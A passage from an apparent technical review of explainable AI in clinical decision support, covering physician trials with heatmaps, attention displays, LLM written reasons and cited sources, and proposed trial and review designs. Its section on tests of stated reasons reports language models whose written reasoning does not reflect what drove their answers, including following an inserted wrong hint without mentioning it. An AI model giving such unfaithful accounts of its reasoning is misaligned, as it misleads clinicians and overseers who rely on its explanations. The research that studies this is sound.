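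Physicians' average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap, but the second increase was not significant. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 explanation methods and chosen the one that best reflected the model's decisions, so they had at least addressed faithfulness before testing the heatmap on physicians.

The AI was correct for 22 of the 25 patients. The neurosurgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with it, so most of their improvement came from moving towards the answers of a model that was usually correct. The heatmaps did not give them enough information to identify the three wrong predictions. Participants rated each heatmap's agreement with their own judgement from 0 to 10. In the paper's printed examples, one heatmap for a correct prediction averaged 3.13 and one for an incorrect prediction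 averaged 6.65, though the researchers question the recorded diagnosis in the second case.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), measured where physicians looked. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulation suite and assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. They prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and could revise the doses after seeing an AI recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were dangerously high or low. Each recommendation had four explanations beside it: the five most important inputs, the most influential training examples, the predicted effect on mortality, and a description of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives.

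Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes hold still on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe recommendations and 75 with safe ones, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Physicians rejected unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but Nagendran and colleagues found no clear sign that the explanations were the reason.

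The explanations could hardly have helped physicians catch unsafe doses, because the researchers showed the same explanations for a given patient whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. They acknowledge this as a limitation. But a real attention display can have the same defect, because attention weights have no sign and so don't show whether an input counted for or against the recommendation.

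### Explanations that name a reason

Two studies of melanoma diagnosis tested a more informative display, which names the visual features that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles and marks where they appear on the lesion. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that these explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system compared with AI without explanations. Accuracy was slightly higher, but not significantly so.

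The follow-up did find a significant gain. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, first with the AI's prediction and later with an explanation as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Since half of the images were melanomas, the 2.8-point gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

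Chanda and colleagues suggest that the second study may have succeeded because its participants had only one task, its classifier was more accurate, and its display showed only the system's highest-confidence explanation. But the dermatologists saw the same images twice, always with the explanation the second time, so some of the gain could come from the second look. The researchers consider this unlikely because physicians are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before.

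The result also does not show whether the explanations helped anyone catch an error. Dermatologists disagreed with the classifier in 109 of 753 cases without explanations and in 95 of 753 with them. If the classifier is usually right, agreeing with it more often raises average accuracy even if physicians also accept more of its mistakes. When the classifier was wrong, the number of eye fixations did not differ significantly between the two phases, but fixation counts do not measure how often dermatologists rejected its prediction.

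### Ranked items from a patient's record

He, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment whose display most resembles a list of highlighted findings, reported in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. They used a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its display can list the ten items from the record that most affected the dose, including pairs of items that act together, as measured by a variant of Shapley values.

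Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. Their choices differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when they saw the recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The explanation's advantage over the dose alone was not significant. Clinicians with one to three years of experience did significantly better with the full system than alone, but more senior clinicians did not.

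He and colleagues had also adjusted the explanations to agree with medical knowledge by adding rules to the score calculation, for example to prevent a fall in blood glucose from appearing as a reason for more insulin. The overlap between the items experts considered most important and the top ten on the list rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. The rules changed the explanations but not the dosing model, so they made the list more plausible without necessarily making it more faithful.

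In ten further cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but replaced the explanation with a faulty one, made by shuffling the items and their scores. On a combined measure of accuracy and confidence, the faulty explanations helped clinicians less and sometimes made them do worse, especially junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians take account of what an explanation contains.

However, the experiment tested bad explanations for good doses, and it is reasonable for a clinician to lose trust in a dose when the reasons given for it make no sense. The result suggests that unfaithful highlights could lead physicians to reject correct recommendations, but it does not show that good highlights help them catch incorrect ones.

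### More confidence without better decisions

Highlights affect confidence more consistently than accuracy. The clinicians in the insulin study rated their confidence at 7.18 out of 10 without AI, 7.79 with the dose and 8.49 with the explanation. Higher confidence is useful if the decision is correct, but it could make a physician less likely to look for the asthma in the propranolol patient's record.

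Physicians' opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to how they use it. In the intensive care study, physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of the four types did not correlate with how much they looked at each one.

RSNA (2024) similarly reports on a chest X-ray study in which physicians seemed to rely too much on AI advice that pointed to a specific area of the image. Cabitza (2023) studied 12 radiologists reading knee scans and 44 people reading ECGs, and describes a "white-box paradox", in which adding explanations has no effect or makes decisions worse. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a more favorable result, but the study included only four radiologists, all from one institute.

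Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Explanations that show similar cases or name clinical concepts were associated with better results in several studies. Attributions, which include heatmaps, more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions and automation bias remained unclear. The reviewers describe the evidence as methodologically fragile.

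### How far the results apply to attention displays

None of the main experiments showed physicians a transformer's attention weights.

| Study | What clinicians saw | Wrong recommendations per clinician | Comparison with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Suggested category, with an optional heatmap | 12 | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmap on a chest X-ray | 3 | Yes, separate groups |
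| Jin and colleagues | Heatmap on a brain scan | 3 | Yes, same physicians |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Ranked inputs and three other explanations | 2 | No |
| Chanda and colleagues (2025) | Named skin features and their location | About 2, if the classifier did as well as in testing | Yes, same physicians |
| He and colleagues | Ranked items from the record | None by design | Yes, same physicians |

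A developer cannot cite these studies as direct evidence for or against an attention display, but they are still relevant because physicians respond to what is on the screen, not the method that produced it. If attention and SHAP both put tremor, heart rate and blood pressure at the top of the list, in the same format, a physician will presumably react to both lists the same way.

Highlights from a record might be more useful than heatmaps. A bright patch on a scan leaves the physician to work out which feature the model used, while an entry such as "asthma" is a named finding that the physician can look up. The insulin study is the best evidence here on that question, but its eight clinicians were too few to settle it.

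### Why explanations fail to expose errors

Nagendran and colleagues describe the sequence of events that designers hope for. A physician receives unsafe advice, reads the explanation, notices something wrong with it or finds nothing in it to justify the advice, and rejects the advice. Researchers disagree about where this sequence fails.

Lack of training may be one reason. Less experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often in the mammography experiment, and Jabbour argues that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. But general training in AI does not seem to be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received erroneous suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified ones. The course did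 not prevent this harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Chanda and colleagues argue instead in their 2024 paper that highlights show which part of an image the model used but not why. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole will assume that the model used it, although the model may have used something else there. Jin and colleagues similarly conclude that their heatmaps failed because they gave no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features. The significant gain from named features in the 2025 melanoma study fits this explanation. It does not explain the result of Jabbour's trial, where the location alone was enough to show that the biased model was using the wrong part of the X-ray.

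Checking a recommendation may also take more effort than accepting it. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI helps most when physicians can check its output easily, for example by looking at a marked spot during a colonoscopy. Checking a diagnosis, however, can require much the same reasoning as making one. The melanoma study gives some indication of the extra effort. When dermatologists agreed with the classifier, they made 16.7 fixations per image with explanations and 14.2 without. But effort cannot fully explain Jabbour's result either, because a physician can see at a glance that a highlight is outside the lungs.

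In that trial, the most likely failure was that physicians did not understand what the heatmap implied about the advice, and training on that display might have helped. The propranolol patient presents a different problem, because a list that omits the asthma looks sensible even to a physician who fully understands the display. The physician has to do as much work to find the error as before the system existed. Better training would not reduce that work, but a separate contraindication alert would.

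### Enough wrong recommendations

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether highlights help physicians catch errors, because most recommendations are correct. Suppose a system is right for 90 of 100 patients. With the recommendation alone, physicians decide correctly for 80 of those 90 patients and for 5 of the other 10. With highlights, they decide correctly for 84 of the 90 and 3 of the 10. Total accuracy rises from 85% to 87%, but when the system is wrong, physicians now make the wrong decision for 7 of the 10 patients instead of 5.

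A trial should therefore report results separately for correct and wrong recommendations. The most direct measure is resistance to wrong advice:

$$\text{resistance}=\frac{\text{right at first and still right after wrong advice}}{\text{right at first and then given wrong advice}}$$

This measure leaves out physicians who were wrong at first. Some of them may have overlooked the asthma and could benefit from seeing it highlighted, so the trial should also report how many changed from a wrong answer to a right one.

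The number of wrong recommendations determines what the trial can detect. If resistance is p₁ without highlights and p₂ with them, the number of usable responses for each group, with the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 responses per group. If each physician receives ten wrong recommendations and initially judged eight of those cases correctly, each group needs 49 physicians. But responses from the same physician tend to be alike, and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them raises the requirement by a factor of 1.7, to 82 physicians per group. The brain tumor study had at most 105 responses to wrong predictions across all participants, so it could easily have missed a difference of this size.

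Using a realistic error rate makes the trial much longer. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, a physician has to review about 200 cases to see ten errors. Researchers can include more errors to save time, as Dratsch and colleagues did, but physicians who notice frequent mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. As a compromise, researchers can vary the error rate between groups and see whether physicians' resistance to wrong recommendations changes.

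### Comparison groups and realistic errors

The comparison that matters most is between AI with highlights and AI without them. A study that compares the full system only with unaided physicians would credit the highlights with any benefit of the recommendation itself. For an attention display, a developer could randomly assign physicians to four groups:

1. No AI.
2. The recommendation alone.
3. The recommendation with the highlights that the system produces.
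4. The recommendation with the same number of findings chosen at random from the record.

The fourth group shows whether the content of the highlights matters or only their presence. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which people followed advice more when it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality. They propose a similar design for future work, pairing both safe and unsafe advice with good, poor or no explanations. A developer could add a group for an alternative safeguard, such as withholding uncertain recommendations, but would need separate trials for written reasons or citations.

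Separate groups also avoid the main weakness of the melanoma, insulin and brain tumor studies, in which the same physicians always saw the explanation last. If it is hard to recruit enough physicians, each can use several versions of the display, as long as the order is random and the cases differ.

Measuring resistance requires physicians to answer before they see the recommendation, which may not match how the hospital will use the system. The order can affect accuracy, since Cabitza found that readers were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first. If the recommendation will normally appear from the start, the trial should present it that way and compare final answers across the groups, including the one without AI.

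The wrong recommendations should be the model's own errors on real records, shown with the highlights it produced. Invented errors may be too easy to spot, like some of the extreme doses in the intensive care study, or may come with explanations that no real model would generate. The cases should include errors caused by underweighted contraindications, unrecorded findings, and shortcuts. Physicians should work with the full record under normal time pressure, because a four-line summary would make the asthma much easier to find.

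The trial also has to be large enough to detect harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that researchers usually plan trials to detect benefit rather than harm, so a lack of strong evidence of harm does not establish safety. A developer should decide in advance how large a fall in resistance would be unacceptable and recruit enough physicians to rule it out. Jin and colleagues treat simulated studies like theirs as a second phase of evaluation, after tests of the model alone. The third phase is a larger randomized trial in clinical practice, where physicians have other patients waiting and their decisions have consequences.

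## Language models: attention, written reasons and cited sources

Many newer decision support systems use a generative language model, which writes its recommendation as text, one token at a time. For the propranolol patient, such a model might name the drug, give reasons for it and cite a guideline. A developer with access to the model's internals can still extract attention weights, but they are harder to interpret than those of the models described so far. Developers now often show physicians the written reasons or the citations instead.

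### Attention weights in a generative model

A classifier reads its answer from one position, while a generative model computes new attention weights for every token it writes. If the record has 5,000 tokens and the answer has 200, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer computes about a billion attention weights between the answer and the record. The developer has to choose which of the 200 tokens to explain.

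Attention highlights taken from the position that produces the word "propranolol" may mark the model's own words rather than the patient's record. If the model has already written "for a patient with tremor and raised blood pressure, I recommend", that position can draw on this sentence and give the record little weight. Tracing the highlighted words back to the record takes a method such as rollout, which is biased towards the oldest entries.

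Much of the attention weight also goes to tokens with no clinical meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of this effect, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that this happens because the weights have to sum to 1 even when nothing in the input matches the query, and the first token is always available to take the surplus. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern is useful to the model, and found that the length of the input influences it.

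Suppose that in one head of the propranolol model, the first token takes 0.90 of the attention weight and has a value of zero. The four findings share the remaining 0.10 in their usual proportions, so tremor gets 0.058 and asthma 0.008. The head then adds 0.10 to the log-odds of propranolol instead of 1.03. If the developer hides the first token and rescales the rest to 100%, the display shows tremor at 58% and asthma at 8%, as before. A physician could not tell from this display that the head had hardly any effect on the recommendation.

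Hospitals that use a closed model through a vendor's interface cannot compute attention displays, and they may not receive all the text the model writes. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 language models on medical questions and could not obtain the reasoning text of the three closed ones.

### An anesthesia model with highlights and written reasons

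Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, built a model that produces both kinds of explanation. It reads a patient's record before surgery and assigns one of five classes of anesthetic risk, where class I is a healthy patient. They trained LLaMA-3, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, further on data from 17,143 patients at one hospital in Taiwan.

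To produce the highlights, Chen and colleagues averaged the last layer's attention weights over all heads, merged pieces of words into phrases, and ranked the phrases by the weight they received from the final output token. For one class III patient, the top 30 phrases included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old". They did not test whether deleting these phrases changed the predicted class. They report that some phrases with high weights were administrative or nonspecific, and advise treating the attention results as exploratory. Yet they also write that the displays "confirm" a focus on terms that mirrors clinical reasoning, although a list of weights cannot confirm this.

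Chen and colleagues trained the model to output only the risk class and measured its accuracy without asking for reasons. To get written reasons, they added a request for an explanation to the prompt and ran the model again. These reasons are not a record of how the model reached its first answer, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an explanation can itself change a model's decision.

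Two anesthesiologists rated the written reasons for 40 patients. They found no invented facts in 86.25% of their ratings and a major one in 6.25%, and they judged the reasons coherent with the principles of the classification in 91.25%. They saw the patient's record and the reasons, but not the class the model had predicted. Their ratings are therefore evidence that the text was mostly accurate and plausible, but not that it explained the prediction.

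The data preparation could also produce misleading reasons, because the researchers' software recorded missing lab results as "normal". A patient whose kidney function nobody had measured could receive a written reason that cites normal kidney function, and the text given to the model would seem to confirm it.

The model classified 78.0% of test patients correctly, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost, an older method based on decision trees. It misclassified every class I patient in the test set and put most class IV patients, who have life-threatening disease, in class III. One of its inputs was the anesthesia plan, which staff may choose partly because of the patient's risk. Accuracy fell to 73.4% when the researchers left the plan out. This comparison is better evidence of what the model relied on than the attention display, but it applies to the whole test set, not to individual patients.

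### What written reasons can express

A sentence can express things that an attention weight cannot, for example that asthma is a reason to avoid propranolol, that the patient has never had heart block, or that two drugs are dangerous together. The physician can also check each statement against the record.

Written reasons are additional output from the model, so they are less directly connected to its recommendation than attention weights, which are part of the computation that produced it. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes step-by-step reasoning before its answer, so the answer can draw on that reasoning. Reasons written after the answer cannot have influenced it.

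Written reasons can be unfaithful by citing a finding that did not affect the recommendation or by omitting one that did. In the one-layer model, deleting the raised blood pressure left the probability of propranolol at 0.74. The explanation "Propranolol will control the tremor and also lower the blood pressure" would therefore be partly unfaithful, even though the pharmacology is sound, because the recommendation did not depend on the blood pressure.

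### Tests of the stated reasons

Several groups tested language models' medical reasoning in 2026 by changing the question and checking whether the answer changed. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

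They also gave each question an extra line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. Models can be expected to follow an explicit hint, but a physician who read most of these explanations would not have learned that the hint had decided the answer. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might have a similar effect.

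In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions, then removed each concept from the question. Removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time overall and 19.2% of the time when the concept was a symptom. The answer changed less often when it was originally correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

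Part of this may simply reflect how exam questions are written. They usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may change nothing even if the model used it, as with self-repair. Afolabi and colleagues therefore describe their 10% as a lower bound.

Chance can push the figures in the other direction. OpenBioLLM, the least consistent model that Bolla and colleagues tested, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an unchanged question. Its answer changed after 28% of the removals. If the removal runs used the same random sampling as the repeated runs, chance could account for nearly all these changes.

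Xu and colleagues edited details that a clinician would notice, such as the patient's age, the severity of a condition, or whether a symptom was present. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. For example, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. A small Llama model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug.

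The 72.9% probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them, so the models were often right not to change it. A faithful explanation also need not mention a detail that made no difference. Two other results from Xu and colleagues are stronger evidence of a problem. Accuracy stayed about the same when they corrupted the written reasoning and had the model continue from it, and when they did not ask for reasoning at all. On these questions, the answer apparently did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

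Most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested were small, and the large models in all three studies have since been replaced by newer ones. The tests also used multiple-choice exam questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) identifies the lack of a test for free-text answers about patients over time as the main gap. The review also argues that ratings of correctness or completeness cannot replace such a test, because a model can be correct and complete even if its stated reasoning did not cause its answer.

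A developer can adapt the deletion test to written reasons:

1. Run the model several times on the unchanged record to learn how often the recommendation varies by chance.
2. Delete each finding that the reasons cite, along with anything else that reveals it, and run the model several times again.
3. Do the same for findings that the reasons leave out, especially contraindications.
4. Compare how often the recommendation changes with the variation in step 1.

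The developer needs step 3 to catch omissions like the unmentioned hints. If deleting asthma from the input changes the recommendation, but the written reasons never mentioned asthma, those reasons left out something the model used.

### Cited sources

Many medical language models now use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a library of guidelines, textbooks or studies and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model then writes an answer that cites them.

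A citation gives the physician something outside the model to check. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much like that of the propranolol patient. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heart. Without tools, OpenAI's o3 model recommended adenosine, the standard drug. With a search tool, it looked up whether adenosine was safe in asthma, found a guideline that advised against the drug, and switched to verapamil. The physician could read both the search and the guideline.

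Three physicians compared the two versions' reasoning on 315 cases and preferred the version with tools in 84.1% of them. These preferences measure plausibility, and Yan and colleagues found that the physicians still sometimes gave the top rank to incorrect answers from that version.

The search helped because it started from the patient's asthma. A search for "essential tremor treatment" would find *Managing Essential Tremor*, which lists propranolol as a first-choice drug. The citation would be genuine and the quotation accurate, but propranolol would still be the wrong recommendation for this patient.

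A model may also cite a passage that did not influence its answer. If the model would have recommended propranolol without the passage, the passage supports the recommendation but does not explain why the model made it. The developer can test this by removing the passage and running the model again.

The opposite problem is a model that follows its sources too closely. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took questions that came with evidence from clinical trials and replaced the real treatments with made-up words or toxic substances. The models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and, by reflecting it accurately, gave dangerous answers confidently and without caveats.

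| | Written reasons | Cited sources |
|---|---|---|
| What the physician sees | An argument from the patient's findings to the recommendation | A passage from a guideline, drug label or study |
| What the physician can check | Whether the findings are in the record and the argument makes sense | Whether the passage supports the claim and applies to this patient |
| How it can misdescribe the model | It cites findings that made no difference or omits ones that did | The model would have given the same answer without the passage |
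| How it can make a wrong recommendation look right | It argues fluently from the findings that favor the drug | The passage supports the drug in general but not for this patient |
| How to test it | Delete findings from the record and run the model again | Remove or replace the passage and run the model again |

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Trials have produced little evidence that highlights help physicians reject wrong advice. Written reasons could do better because they give the physician an argument to examine, but they could also be more persuasive. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study in which written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

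In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group, of 24 radiologists, worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's output, including any errors, in one of three formats.

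| What radiologists saw | Radiologists | GPT-4 correct | Change in accuracy compared with no model | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis alone | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | 30 | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

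Where the last column has two figures, the lower one is for cases in which the accompanying text was correct but the diagnosis was wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Step-by-step reasoning was also 7.2 points better than the diagnosis alone (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with no real explanation. They followed correct diagnoses slightly more often, and they also saw more correct diagnoses, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

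The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it had no significant advantage among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists' accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists did not record an answer before seeing GPT-4's, and some who gave the wrong diagnosis might have reached it on their own, so the trial cannot measure resistance to wrong advice.

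In this trial, radiologists repeated the model's mistakes most often when it gave a ranked list. This matters for US developers because the FDA's guidance favors a list of options over a single specific output. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages physicians from thinking of others. One trial of 20 cases is weak evidence for avoiding lists, but a developer who uses a list to qualify for the exclusion should test how physicians respond when the right answer is missing from it.

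### Citations in the CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use citations in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers with links to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

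Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Overall, they resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 decisions (64.6%), but this rate differed greatly according to how they had rated the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
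| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Relying on a supportive citation was usually sensible. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one citation supportive, CORA's answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Relying on citations helped physicians correct their own mistakes, but it also led them to abandon correct answers in the less common cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even if it lacks the evidence needed to settle the question.

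The split by citation support was not randomized. Physicians decided for themselves which citations were supportive after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who were unsure of an answer might have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to change their minds, so the passage may not have caused the change. The groups of 25 and 23 decisions are also small, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 79.2% to 100% without a supportive citation and 17.2% to 52.6% with one.

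No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show whether citations made physicians more or less resistant overall. Some of the rise in accuracy may also come from answering each question a second time. The results may be better than they would be in practice, because the study required physicians to assess every passage before they gave a final answer, and a busy physician may not open any.

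### Wrong advice and AI-trained physicians

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomized trial in Pakistan designed to measure how far physicians over-rely on ChatGPT. The 44 participants are the physicians mentioned earlier who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, which covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

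*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% with unmodified recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. If the whole loss in reasoning scores came from the three cases with errors, the loss averaged about 28 points per case.

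Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Leaving the use of a system to the physician's judgement therefore did not prevent the harm. The trial had no group without AI and did not compare kinds of explanation, so it cannot show whether reasons or citations would have reduced the loss. Errors in half of the recommendations are also far more than a hospital should accept from a real system.

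A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning instead of an explanation. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

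This benefit is clearer than most trials of explanations have found, perhaps because physicians could use the rating to decide which recommendations to doubt and then work out the reasons themselves. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The ratings can also flag an error only if the other models detect it, and they could not detect one that resulted from an unrecorded asthma diagnosis.

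## Designing the physician's review

Software can enforce much of the procedure a physician follows to review a recommendation. The procedure below suits decisions that can wait a few minutes. Urgent decisions leave too little time for it, which is also why the FDA treats software for time-critical use as a device.

1. The physician reads the record and enters a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation.
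2. The software shows the recommendation with its probability, any contraindication alert, and a list of missing inputs.
3. Below these, it lists a few findings for the recommendation and a few against it, with more detail on request.
4. If the software has reason to doubt the recommendation, it adds a warning or withholds the recommendation.
5. The physician decides. The software stores the first answer, the final answer and the reason for any change.
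6. A second clinician reviews the most serious disagreements.

None of the studies below tested the whole sequence. The evidence for individual steps ranges from a randomized experiment with 259 clinicians to the opinions of five people.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A physician who has already read the old diagnoses and chosen another tremor drug can compare propranolol with that choice. But answering before seeing the AI's advice gives only limited protection against wrong advice. Physicians in the CORA study first answered every question alone, yet they gave up 17 of 48 correct answers after wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment that also collected independent assessments first, reports that wrong AI guidance overturned correct assessments at a rate of 7%. Cabitza even found that readers did better when they saw the AI's answer first.

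The stronger reason to ask physicians for their own answer before they see the system's is that a hospital otherwise cannot tell whether a physician agreed with the system or deferred to it.

Because the extra step takes time, a hospital could require it only for drugs that can do serious harm and for a random sample of other recommendations. Two short questions would be enough: which drug the physician would choose, and whether anything in the history rules a drug out. To answer the second, the physician would need to look at the old diagnoses before seeing a ranked list that could make them seem unimportant.

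The software should store these answers without passing them to the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that a clinician's own assessment can make an AI's advice more accurate or more harmful. If a language model received the physician's provisional choice of propranolol, it might recommend the drug for that reason, and the physician would mistake the recommendation for an independent second opinion.

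### What the physician sees first

Clinicians seem to care more about how certain a prediction is than about the words a model highlights. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by study design, with help from a transformer that showed its prediction and highlighted words in each abstract. They rated the predicted probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness and the highlighted words about 3 at best.

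Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. Six wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Most did not mind when two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was correct.

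But a probability can also mislead. The article classifier had an average F1 score of 0.97, so the experts rarely saw it fail. The propranolol model gives the drug a higher probability when nobody recorded the patient's asthma, so the list of missing inputs belongs beside the probability.

Seven of Rahman and colleagues' interviewees wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. That is reasonable for highlights, which a physician can open when a recommendation is surprising, but a contraindication alert should appear whether or not the physician asks for it.

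### How to draw the highlights

The article-sorting study compared three ways of showing attention weights in text: shading the background of each word, varying the brightness of the letters, and placing a bar under each word. Bars let readers compare values most precisely, but the experts liked them least. Where the study reports significant differences, average ratings were 1.57 to 1.75 for bars and 2.03 to 2.58 for shading and brightness.

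| Self-rated workload | No highlights | Background shading | Brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 46.1 | 37.2 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Time pressure | 44.2 | 36.5 | 49.4 | 52.5 |
| Frustration | 27.8 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 49.4 |

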